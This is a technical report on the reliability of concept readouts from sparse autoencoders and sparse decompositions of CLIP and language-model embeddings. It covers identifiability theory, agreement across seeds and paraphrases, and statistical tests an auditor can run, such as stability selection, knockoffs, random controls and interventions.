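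The relaxation does little for pairs of atoms. If "sofa" and "couch" are each active on some inputs, a random draw can pick one input where "sofa" is active and another where "couch" is, so S can contain both atoms even if they never occur together. δ is therefore at least as large as the highest similarity between any two atoms in use. The relaxation helps with larger groups of atoms, because most of them never occur.

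To measure the condition, Nelson and colleagues use the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the table of inner products between the atoms in S. These would all equal 1 if the atoms were at right angles, so the score is their average squared distance from 1:

R(S) = average of (λᵢ − 1)²

This equals the sum of an atom's squared similarities with the others in S, averaged over the atoms. The researchers take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder scores on one input, rather than drawing pairs of inputs. The atoms that score just below the active ones tend to resemble them, so this method selects groups that are likely to cause problems.

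In 768 dimensions, 80 random directions would have an R(S) of about 0.10. The standard SAE on Pythia scored 0.183, and adding R(S) to the training loss as a penalty brought a modified SAE down to 0.114, close to the random value. But R(S) is an average, while δ depends on the worst combination of weights. Even a typical group of 80 random directions has a δ of about 0.75, by a rough calculation.

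### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs trained on the same distribution must have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if:

- both satisfy aRIP at some level δ below 1;
- each atom is the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and any two atoms also occur in supports that have nothing in common;
- the weights on each observed support vary in all k directions;
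- the inputs have bounded length;
- the weights are the best least-squares fit on their support;
- the residual is never longer than a small limit ε.

The proof extends Hillar and Sommer's argument from planes to k-dimensional subspaces and allows for small residuals. Enough of the activations that share a support in the first SAE must also share one in the second, so the atoms in the two supports span nearly the same subspace. The lines where such subspaces meet then identify the matching atoms.

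If aᵢ is an atom in the first SAE and a′ᵢ its match, with the sign adjusted, the theorem gives

‖aᵢ − a′ᵢ‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α) × 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

Here ζ measures how varied the weights are, and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) measures how far aRIP keeps different supports apart. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds go to zero as ε does.

The second condition is necessary because two SAEs can satisfy aRIP and still disagree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can exactly reconstruct activations that lie along a single direction v. In a simple version of its construction, every activation is a positive multiple of v. One SAE builds v from two atoms at 45 degrees on either side of it, and another does the same in a perpendicular plane. The atoms within each SAE are at right angles, so δ is zero, yet the closest atoms from different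 SAEs have a similarity of only 0.5. The theorem excludes this case because each SAE's two atoms are always active together.

After the paper was accepted, its authors began translating the proofs into the Lean proof language with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that their original condition on the weights was too weak. It required the weights to vary among inputs that share a support in the first SAE, but the proof needs them to vary among inputs that share a support in both SAEs, so they corrected the condition. The Lean version covers the main argument but not the step that derives this variation from the probability distribution. It also shows that the least-squares condition is unnecessary.

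The limit on the residual is the hardest condition to meet. For inputs of length one and k = 40, the formula allows a residual of at most about 0.007, even if every atom in use were at right angles to the rest. The Pythia SAEs had mean squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179, so their typical residual was about 0.4, roughly sixty times the limit. The theorem helps explain what makes codes repeatable, but an auditor can't cite it as a guarantee for these SAEs.

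### What happened in the experiments

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard TopK SAE, one after another. The first allows negative weights and keeps the k largest in absolute value. An SAE with only positive weights often learns an atom and its near-opposite separately, which uses up capacity and raises the coherence. The second change adds the aRIP penalty. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with one that revises its code over five steps.

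All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time. The researchers compared the supports from the encoder and also those from orthogonal matching pursuit run on each learned dictionary. On Pythia-160M, agreement across seeds was:

| SAE | Atom similarity | Overlap from encoder | Overlap from matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed weights | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
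| Signed weights and aRIP penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

With matching pursuit, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47, although the atoms became slightly less similar. This supports the idea that the shape of the dictionary affects codes separately from its stability. But with the encoder, the penalty lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.53, so an auditor who used the encoder would have been better off without the penalty. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised both overlaps, with the encoder's rising from 0.52 to 0.59.

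Signed weights gave the largest improvement on Pythia. They also bring back the problem of explaining what a negative amount of a concept means, so the most repeatable readout may not be the easiest to understand.

The five-step encoder behaved very differently on artificial data built from 4,096 random atoms. With signed weights and a one-pass encoder, the atoms had a similarity of 0.94 across seeds. Matching pursuit gave an overlap of 0.91 but the one-pass encoder gave only 0.49, so the low overlap came from the encoder, not the dictionary. With five steps and the aRIP penalty, the encoder's overlap rose to 0.997. On Pythia, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but the least repeatable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, since the encoder can clearly find good codes.

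### Why one pass is not enough

The artificial data show an amortisation gap, which is the difference between the code an encoder predicts and the best code a solver could find for the same input. "Amortised" means that the encoder is trained once, after which each new code takes little compute. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) introduced this analysis for SAEs in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They proved that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have a gap if it has to handle all codes with up to K active concepts, where K is at least 2 and there are more concepts than dimensions. This holds even when the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry and the codes are recoverable in principle.

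An encoder computes thousands of scores from a few hundred numbers, so each atom's score includes contributions from other active atoms. Suppose that 40 of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions are active with equal weights, and the encoder scores each atom by its inner product with the embedding. By a rough calculation, the contributions to an inactive atom's score have a standard deviation of 0.23 times the weight of an active atom. With about 4,000 inactive atoms, the highest of their scores will be around 0.8 times that weight, enough to displace a real but weaker concept. Matching pursuit reduces the problem by subtracting the contribution of the atoms already chosen before it selects the next one.

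*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training makes it return an optimal code for every activation. More data may not close the gap. In an artificial test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that a method that solves for each input's code separately recovered the concepts almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, while SAEs still had a gap however much data they were trained on.

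Solving also improves the fit of existing SAEs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept trained dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, which reduced reconstruction error by 15% to 25%. But matching pursuit gave less overlap between seeds than the encoder did for all four designs on Pythia, so a better fit doesn't guarantee better agreement. Matching pursuit chooses atoms one at a time, so a small difference between dictionaries can change an early choice and all the later ones. Two encoders of the same form may also agree partly because they make similar approximations.

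### Solving for each input during training

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, first checked how much of the error in SAE codes comes from the encoder. They built 768-dimensional activations from random atoms, with 60 active on average, and trained SAEs on a million of them. They then froze each dictionary and solved a nonnegative Lasso for every input. Atom recovery below is the average similarity between learned and true atoms, and code recovery is the average correlation between learned and true weights:

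| SAE | True atoms | Atom recovery | Code recovery, encoder | Code recovery, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

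Solving for the codes removes most of their error when the dictionary is nearly right, but a better solver barely improves them when the dictionary is wrong.

The method, ConSDL, therefore solves for the codes throughout training. For each batch of activations, it runs 30 steps of a Lasso solver, then refits the chosen weights without the Lasso penalty, which shrinks them. It then holds these codes fixed while it adjusts the dictionary to reduce the residual. A further penalty pushes apart very similar atoms that are active on the same input. ConSDL recovered atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, which varied the number of atoms and how unevenly they occurred.

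Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries on real activations from CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using three seeds in each of 36 settings. ConSDL's atoms had an average similarity of 0.84 across seeds, and the weights on matched atoms had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six SAE designs, but that comparison is lenient because some of the designs did badly. Compared with the SAE design that had the highest four-model average on each measure, ConSDL's atom similarity was 1.9% higher and its weight correlation 13.3% higher. On Pythia alone, its atom similarity was 0.8% lower than the best design's, and its weight correlation was 1.1% higher.

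The same experiments include a clear example of stable atoms with unstable codes: MP-SAE, which builds its codes by matching pursuit. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. On images of handwritten digits, it learned a more coherent dictionary than one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it chose for each image were less similar to one another. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, its atoms were more similar across seeds than TopK's (0.82 against 0.73), but its codes were less correlated (0.49 against 0.69). About a quarter of its atoms were duplicates or never active, and duplicates can make a dictionary look more stable than it is.

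The SAE with signed weights and the aRIP penalty also did worse than TopK on codes, with an average correlation of 0.43. This conflicts with Nelson and colleagues' results, but they measured overlap between supports and used a different training recipe. In a separate comparison on CLIP in *Beyond SAEs*, the penalised SAE scored higher than TopK, at 0.59 versus 0.50. It is too early to say which SAE is more repeatable in general.

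Switching methods can also change the readout, even when both methods are fairly stable. On CLIP, one atom in a ReLU SAE responded to beer bottles and related objects in general, while ConSDL had five similar atoms for narrower things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. An auditor could reproduce either result with a new seed and still not know which level of detail the network uses.

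The extra computing time is manageable for an audit. With the largest dictionary on Pythia, ConSDL took about ten times as long to train as TopK and about 8 microseconds to process each activation. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, the largest with 162 million parameters, so the gains may not hold for much larger ones.

### Does agreement mean that the codes are right?

On the artificial data, methods that agreed across seeds also tended to recover the true atoms and codes. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. Choi and colleagues take this as support for using agreement as a complementary measure on real activations, but they warn that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

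The correlation may well be lower on real activations. Each point in the comparison is one method in one setting, and the settings range from easy to very hard. Easy settings raise both agreement and recovery, so much of the correlation could come from differences in difficulty. An auditor with one network wants to know whether the more repeatable of two methods is also the more accurate on that network, and a correlation across settings may not show this.

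The artificial activations are also exact sums of random atoms that occur independently. A correct dictionary exists, and runs that miss it tend to miss it in different ways. Real activations may contain curved concepts or concepts that nearly always occur together, and every run could make the same mistake, as with the "blue square" atoms. ConSDL's own penalty could cause such a mistake. It does little harm when the true atoms are nearly perpendicular, but if a network represents "woman" and "swimwear" with similar directions and they often occur together, the penalty would tend to push their atoms apart in every run.

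### When the wording changes

A readout can also change when the dictionary and encoder are both fixed. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether TopK features (atoms, in this report's terms) that are active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations, had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages, and reviewed the paraphrases by hand. For each passage, they averaged the activations over its tokens and computed one code from the average. Sensitivity is the share of features active on the original that are also active on the paraphrase.

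When the wording changed, common features, active on at least half of activations, nearly always stayed active, but rare features, active on 0.5% to 5%, often did not. In an SAE with 12,288 atoms and k = 128, the sensitivity of rare features was 0.585 on the 148 pairs that the researchers used to develop their methods and 0.467 on 1,712 new pairs, so fewer than half of the rare features stayed active on the new pairs.

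To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Dictionary size made little difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. The same increase in k reduced the reconstruction error of the largest SAEs from 1.35 to 0.89. An auditor who chose k by reconstruction alone would have picked the setting with the least reliable rare concepts.

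The cut-off below which TopK discards scores explains much of this. With k = 128, the scores on either side of it differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of cases. Of the features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. For example, when a passage saying that the band BIGBANG "transcends language" was paraphrased to say that it surpasses language barriers, one feature fell from rank 128 to rank 155 and dropped out.

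Some dropouts are probably correct, because a feature that represents a particular word should disappear when the word does. The study doesn't separate these from cases where the code loses a meaning that the text still has. It also applies SAEs trained on single tokens to averages over whole passages, which may make the codes less stable than in normal use. But it leaves out features active on less than 0.5% of activations. In the largest SAE, these were nearly three quarters of the features that were ever active, and a feature for a hidden trigger could well be among them.

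Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps a passage's active features ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On the new pairs, this raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction. Forcing a wider gap at the cut-off for all inputs quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. The size of the problem also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.929 without the term and 0.946 with it, while for Gemma-2-9B the term made no clear difference (0.647 without it and 0.639 with it).

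## Tests an auditor can run on a readout

Agreement across seeds and paraphrases shows how repeatable a method is in general, but an audit often depends on one reported concept. An auditor can test that concept in six ways. It makes sense to start with the early tests, which need only the embedding, the dictionary and a solver. The last test requires changing an embedding and seeing how that affects the network's output.

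### Remove the concept and solve again

The auditor deletes the concept from the dictionary, solves again with the same settings and refits the weights by least squares. The auditor then records which concepts replace it and how much worse the fit becomes. Setting the concept's weight to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged isn't enough, because that worsens the fit even when another concept would do just as well.

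Suppose a readout has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the embedding, and "sofa" has a refitted weight of 0.30 and is at right angles to the other reported concepts. Dropping "sofa" without a replacement lowers the similarity to 0.742. If the solver replaces it with "couch", which has a similarity of 0.9 with "sofa", the readout's similarity falls only to 0.789. Measured by the squared residual, "couch" recovers 81% of the loss. "Sofa" therefore fails as a specific finding, so the auditor should delete "couch" too, keep deleting replacements until none recovers much of the loss, and treat the whole group of deleted words as the finding.

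Removing a false concept can improve the fit. In the example with woman, beach and swimwear, deleting swimwear at λ = 0.2 raises the similarity from 0.962 to 1, because the Lasso then returns equal weights for woman and beach.

A large loss of fit shows that the solver found no good substitute in this dictionary, but there may be one outside it. With SpLiCE, a word can look irreplaceable because pruning removed its closest synonyms. *From Weights to Concepts* warns that such pruning makes explanations less precise, and compares SpLiCE's list with a pool of more than 1.3 million concepts. An auditor could restore the pruned synonyms before running the test. Computing the smallest weight a concept can have is more thorough because it covers every code that fits, but solving again without the concept identifies a rival.

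### Solve with random parts of the vocabulary

Removal tests one change to the dictionary, while stability selection makes many random changes and counts how often each concept returns. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed it for ordinary regression in *Stability Selection* (2008). There, it runs a method such as the Lasso on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the method selects often enough.

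"Stability Selection" tests its method on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. The values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so that only those six could have a real connection with the vitamin. Three of the six stood out in the Lasso's results, and when λ was chosen in the usual way, by cross-validation, the Lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. At least four of the six stood out with stability selection, and all six did when each gene was also given a random penalty in every run.

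An auditor can test the decomposition of a single embedding by splitting the vocabulary. The embedding itself has no samples to split, and half of its coordinates are not an independent observation. In *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) split the variables at random into separate groups, run the method on each group, and repeat. For SpLiCE, an auditor could randomly split the 15,000 concepts into two halves 50 times, decompose the embedding with each half, and count how often each concept is selected out of its 50 chances. Beinrucker and colleagues found that such splitting generally helps unless the groups are too small. A small part of the vocabulary usually lacks the right word, so the counts mostly reflect substitutes for it.

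A concept that returns in 10 of its 50 chances depends heavily on which other concepts are available. A low count can also be a false alarm, because near-synonyms split the selections. Suppose an auditor runs the test on many pictures of living rooms, and the solver picks "sofa" for half of them and "couch" for the other half. Neither word passes a cut-off of 60%, although every picture has one or the other. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasises that the method depends on how well its counts rank the variables, and near-duplicates distort that ranking. The remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann also suggest, is to count how often at least one word from a group of near-synonyms returns. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that the result then depends on a clustering that someone chose beforehand.

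A wrong concept can have a high count. At λ = 0.2, swimwear gets a perfect score for an embedding made of woman and beach, because it returns every time it is available. Woman and beach return every time swimwear is missing and never when it is present. An auditor who records only the counts would keep swimwear, so it also helps to record which concepts never appear together.

The method's guarantee doesn't help here either. If a run selects q of p variables on average and the cut-off is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

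q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For 20 concepts out of 15,000 and a cut-off of 0.9, this is 0.03, which would be excellent if the theorem's assumptions held. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected by mistake. But for a beach picture, "swimwear" is a far more likely mistake than "carburettor".

### Plant concepts and count how many come back

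Neither of these tests can check a readout against the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for a real embedding. An auditor can, however, construct artificial embeddings with known concepts. One way is to plant ten atoms by summing them with weights like those in real readouts, then add the residual from an unrelated picture so that the artificial embedding is as hard to fit as a real one. The auditor then runs the audit's own solver on the result. Recall is the share of planted concepts that appear in the readout, and precision is the share of concepts in the readout that were planted.

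The auditor should run this test with the same settings as the audit, because the results depend on them. If the auditor plants equal amounts of woman and beach in the three-atom example, recall and precision are both zero at λ = 0.2, because the readout contains only swimwear. At λ = 0.1, recall is perfect and precision is two thirds. The auditor should also plant the combinations that the audit is about, because words drawn at random are mostly unrelated and easy to tell apart.

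For learned dictionaries, an auditor can start testing earlier, with the training of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, with the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

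When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active atoms across a batch instead of for each input, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the right atoms.

The low recovery rates may be lower than those in a typical audit. These activations had 20 concepts, above the typical-case threshold of about 14 for recovering a code with 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. SpLiCE's codes are well below the corresponding threshold.

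*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some directions tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The benchmark scores each SAE atom as a detector for the direction it matches best, using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions, so the SAEs missed some of the available information.

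Allowing more active atoms raised recall but lowered precision, which is another reason to run the test at the sparsity the audit uses. SAEs that choose atoms by matching pursuit had the best fit but recovered the directions poorly. As the researchers packed the directions into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the directions less well. They improved the fit by using chance overlaps between directions.

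Recall on planted concepts is an optimistic estimate for any real network that is less tidy than the test. The artificial embeddings are sums of atoms by construction, so even perfect recall can't show that the network adds concepts this way. The residual is also borrowed from another picture, so it is unrelated to the planted concepts, whereas a real residual may contain closely related concepts that the dictionary lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" in real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that misses planted concepts is unlikely to do better on real ones.

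### Compare with random controls

A readout may look sensible only because the method gives sensible-looking output for almost anything. An auditor can test for this by replacing part of the process with something random. SpLiCE's comparison with a random vocabulary is one such control. An auditor can just as easily keep the vocabulary and use a random embedding.

A random unit vector in 512 dimensions has an inner product of at least 0.2 with a given atom about three times in a million. With 15,000 atoms, fewer than one random vector in 20 would get any concept from the Lasso at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.1, about 180 atoms on average would reach the threshold before the solver had chosen any. SpLiCE's usual penalties therefore screen out pure noise well, but an auditor who lowers λ to get a longer list quickly loses that protection. Because real embeddings are not random, a concept can pass this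 control and still be a substitute for another, as swimwear is.

For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues made part of the autoencoder random and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. One version kept its random atoms throughout training. Another kept a random encoder, so that chance determined which inputs each atom favoured. A third could move its atoms, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting directions. The researchers report these overall scores:

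| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of the atoms' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An auditor who cites a description score of 0.90 as evidence for an SAE should therefore mention that a partly random one gets 0.87. The third version is less random than it sounds, though, because it can still learn a good deal. Among 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given concept will have a similarity of about 0.1 with it. The permitted movement could raise that to about 0.68, which is still below the 0.7 that studies of repeated training runs require for a match.

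In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each atom, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones that activated the atom. For the largest model, the trained and random networks had overlapping scores on this task. When the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

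Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find an atom for the word "beach" and a language model can describe it accurately. That description is right about the text but provides no evidence that the network has learned anything about beaches. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely an atom's activation is spread over different words. This spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, while atoms in the random networks kept responding to one word or a few. The description scores also separated trained from random networks better for small models than for large ones, so an auditor who runs this control only on a small model may trust the scores too much on a large one.

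In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP embeddings favour particular directions. They took the main directions of variation in a set of embeddings, rescaled them to equal variance, and measured how far the distribution along them departed from a bell curve. A second statistic measured how sparse the coordinates became under the rotation that makes them sparsest. They then applied a different random rotation to each embedding, which preserves its length but destroys any shared directions, and recomputed both statistics. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect if the embeddings favour no direction.

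Embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated versions. Embeddings of pure noise images did not, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81, so the test doesn't find structure everywhere. But passing it is only weak evidence for a concept readout, because two separate clusters of embeddings, say for photographs and drawings, would be enough to pass. The result supports looking for concept directions in CLIP, but it doesn't show that any of them is the direction for the word "beach".

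### Allow for the size of the search

Auditors often look for concepts that distinguish two groups of inputs, such as pictures of men and women. If they test 15,000 concepts using a threshold that an unrelated concept passes by chance one time in 20, about 750 will pass even if none is related to the groups. The false discovery rate is the expected share of these false positives among the reported concepts.

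Knockoffs can control the false discovery rate. For every concept, the auditor generates an artificial copy of its weights across the inputs, without using the group labels. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other concepts as the originals do. The auditor then trains a single classifier to predict the group from the originals and copies together. Each concept's score W is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its copy's coefficient.

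For a concept that adds nothing to the prediction, original and copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many scores at or above t are mistakes. For a target rate q, the method uses the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every concept with a score of at least t. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, applied this idea to concepts learned from images. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to an SAE for Pythia-70M, to find atoms that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. With 4,096 sentences and a target of 10%, it selected 129 of 512 atoms. If the assumptions hold, about 13 of these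 or fewer would be false on average.

The main assumption is that the copies imitate the originals correctly. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, but SAE weights are mostly zero and never negative, so the copies are poor and the 10% may not hold. The SAE also had 32,768 atoms, too many for the method with this amount of data, and the study kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. An atom for a rare trigger would almost certainly have been among the 98% left out.

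Near-synonyms also weaken this test. With standardised weights and this way of making copies, one pair of concepts with a correlation of 0.95 forces every copy in the set to have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. The classifier can then hardly tell originals from copies, so the test misses real associations. Merging near-synonyms beforehand would help.

The method depends on irrelevant atoms scoring below zero about half the time, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing atoms with strongly negative scores as misleading. The test shows that an atom helps predict the label when the other atoms are already known, not that the network uses it, so calling the selected atoms "real" is also too strong. An auditor who named one concept before looking at the data doesn't need the method's correction, but has to be able to show that the choice came first.

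### Change the embedding and see what happens

To find out whether a concept affects what a system does, the auditor has to change it and observe the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this with CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in SpLiCE's readouts, rebuilt the embeddings, and had CLIP judge whether each person was wearing glasses and whether they were a man or a woman. They also trained simple classifiers on the concept weights and removed the same concepts from those:

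| Classifier | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on rebuilt embeddings | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| CLIP on rebuilt embeddings | Gender | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained on concept weights | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Trained on concept weights | Gender | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The small change in gender accuracy is the most informative result, because it shows that the edit was fairly specific. Some of the drop in glasses accuracy was inevitable, because the deleted atoms came from the same text encoder as CLIP's test sentence about glasses. An auditor could check how much this matters by deleting an unrelated concept of the same weight.

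An accuracy of 0.69 also suggests that some information about glasses survived, since guessing would give 0.50 if half the people in the test wore them. Related words such as "sunglasses" may have carried that information. Rebuilding an embedding from its readout discards the residual, which could contain more of it. To test a claim about CLIP itself, it would be better to subtract the concept's contribution from the original embedding and leave everything else unchanged.

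An SAE atom can point in the right direction for a feature and still be inactive when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small artificial network that squeezed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one on the network's activations. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity and checked whether it ever became active when the feature was present. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 atoms never did, compared with 2 in the good SAE. Setting an inactive atom to zero has no effect, so these matches were causally inert.

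The paper's abstract describes the 17 as having passed the usual similarity limit of 0.90, but the text identifies only one that did. In a more tightly controlled re-run, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the limit, and 3 of those were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22. The re-run's figures are fairer but still concerning, because the good SAE's two inert matches had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

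Both of those matches occurred because the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single atom for the line. The atom matched both features because the comparison ignored the sign, but it could activate only for the feature it pointed towards. An auditor can avoid this mistake by using signed similarities. Forcing one of the inert atoms to a negative value strongly increased the feature it had failed to detect, so an atom that is useless for monitoring a network can still be good for steering it.

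Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2-small with 83 hand-written concepts, each defined by eight sentences with the concept and eight without it. Only 7 concepts had a matching atom, even with the limit lowered to 0.5, and one of the 7 was inert. For the typical match, setting the atom to zero changed predictions for its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as predictions for other concepts' words, compared with 134 times in the good artificial SAE. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real networks. Still, the easiest part of the procedure is worth copying: running inputs that clearly contain the concept through the encoder and checking whether the atom becomes active.

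A successful intervention still needs a control, because the SAEs with random parts edited facts as well as fully trained ones did. An auditor can therefore get a specific effect from an atom that training did little to shape. The effect shows that the direction matters to the output, but not that it corresponds to a single concept in the network or that its name is right.

### A record for one concept

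As an example with invented numbers, suppose an auditor examines a system that uses CLIP embeddings to classify photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. For one photograph, SpLiCE at λ = 0.2 gives "ruler" a refitted weight of 0.30, and the whole readout has a similarity of 0.80 with the embedding.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove "ruler" | "Tape measure" replaces it and the similarity falls to 0.780 |
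| Remove both | Nothing replaces them and the similarity falls to 0.742 |
| Split the vocabulary in half 50 times | "Ruler" returns in 42 splits, and at least one of the two words returns in all 50 |
| Plant "ruler" at 0.30 in 200 artificial embeddings | The readout has "ruler" in 151 and at least one of the two words in 183 |
| Build 200 embeddings without either word | The readout has at least one of the two words in 3 |
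| Solve for 200 pictures of noise | Neither word appears |
| Search 400 groups of words for links with the "suspicious" label, with a 10% target | Knockoffs select 31 groups, including the one with these two words |
| Subtract both words from photographs that show a ruler | The classification changes in 9% of them |
| Subtract an unrelated concept of equal weight | The classification changes in 1% of them |

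The auditor can report that the embedding contains something related to measuring tools, and that it affects how the system classifies some photographs. From the record, the auditor has little reason to prefer "ruler" to "tape measure", and can't tell whether the system responds to the tool itself or to something that usually comes with it, such as a close-up view. Photographs of the same moles with and without a ruler would help to settle whether it responds to the tool.

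The available evidence doesn't establish how many splits or how large a change is enough. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat their cut-off as a setting to choose, and found that values between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results in their data. The 10% target for false discoveries is also a convention. Bal lowered the similarity limit from 0.90 to 0.5 when moving from an artificial network to a real one. An auditor should choose the pass marks before running the tests and publish the numbers so that readers with stricter standards can apply their own.

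## What audits could and could not conclude from concept readouts

Auditors mostly use readouts to support four kinds of claim: that a concept is common in a dataset, that training changed a model's concepts, that a model is hiding something, and that a concept is absent. Each needs a different sort of uniqueness. Anyone can check whether a concept is common by looking at the data, but a claim that a concept is absent depends almost entirely on the readout.

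### A concept is common in a dataset

This claim is about the pictures, not the network. The readout only has to suggest what to look for in them, so the decomposition doesn't have to be unique in any of the four senses, as long as someone looks at the pictures afterwards.

In CIFAR100, SpLiCE ranked "swimwear" and "bra" among the top ten concepts for the "woman" class, while the only clothing words in the top 50 for the "man" class were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then found that a group of four words, "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear", was much more likely to be active for women. Inspecting the pictures confirmed at least 70 cases out of 600.

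That is about 12% of the class, and it would remain true even if SpLiCE were badly wrong about everything else. The comparison with men is less certain because the count covers only the women's pictures. The difference between the classes therefore still depends on the readouts, and "trunks" can also refer to parts of trees or elephants, or to luggage. Counting the men in swimming trunks would settle the comparison.

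SpLiCE linked ImageNet's monarch butterflies to "lilac flowers", and the same check showed that nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set contained purple flowers. But a word in a readout doesn't always name an object in the picture. The readout for one photograph of a sign included the sign's text, so "beach" could come from a signpost in a car park.

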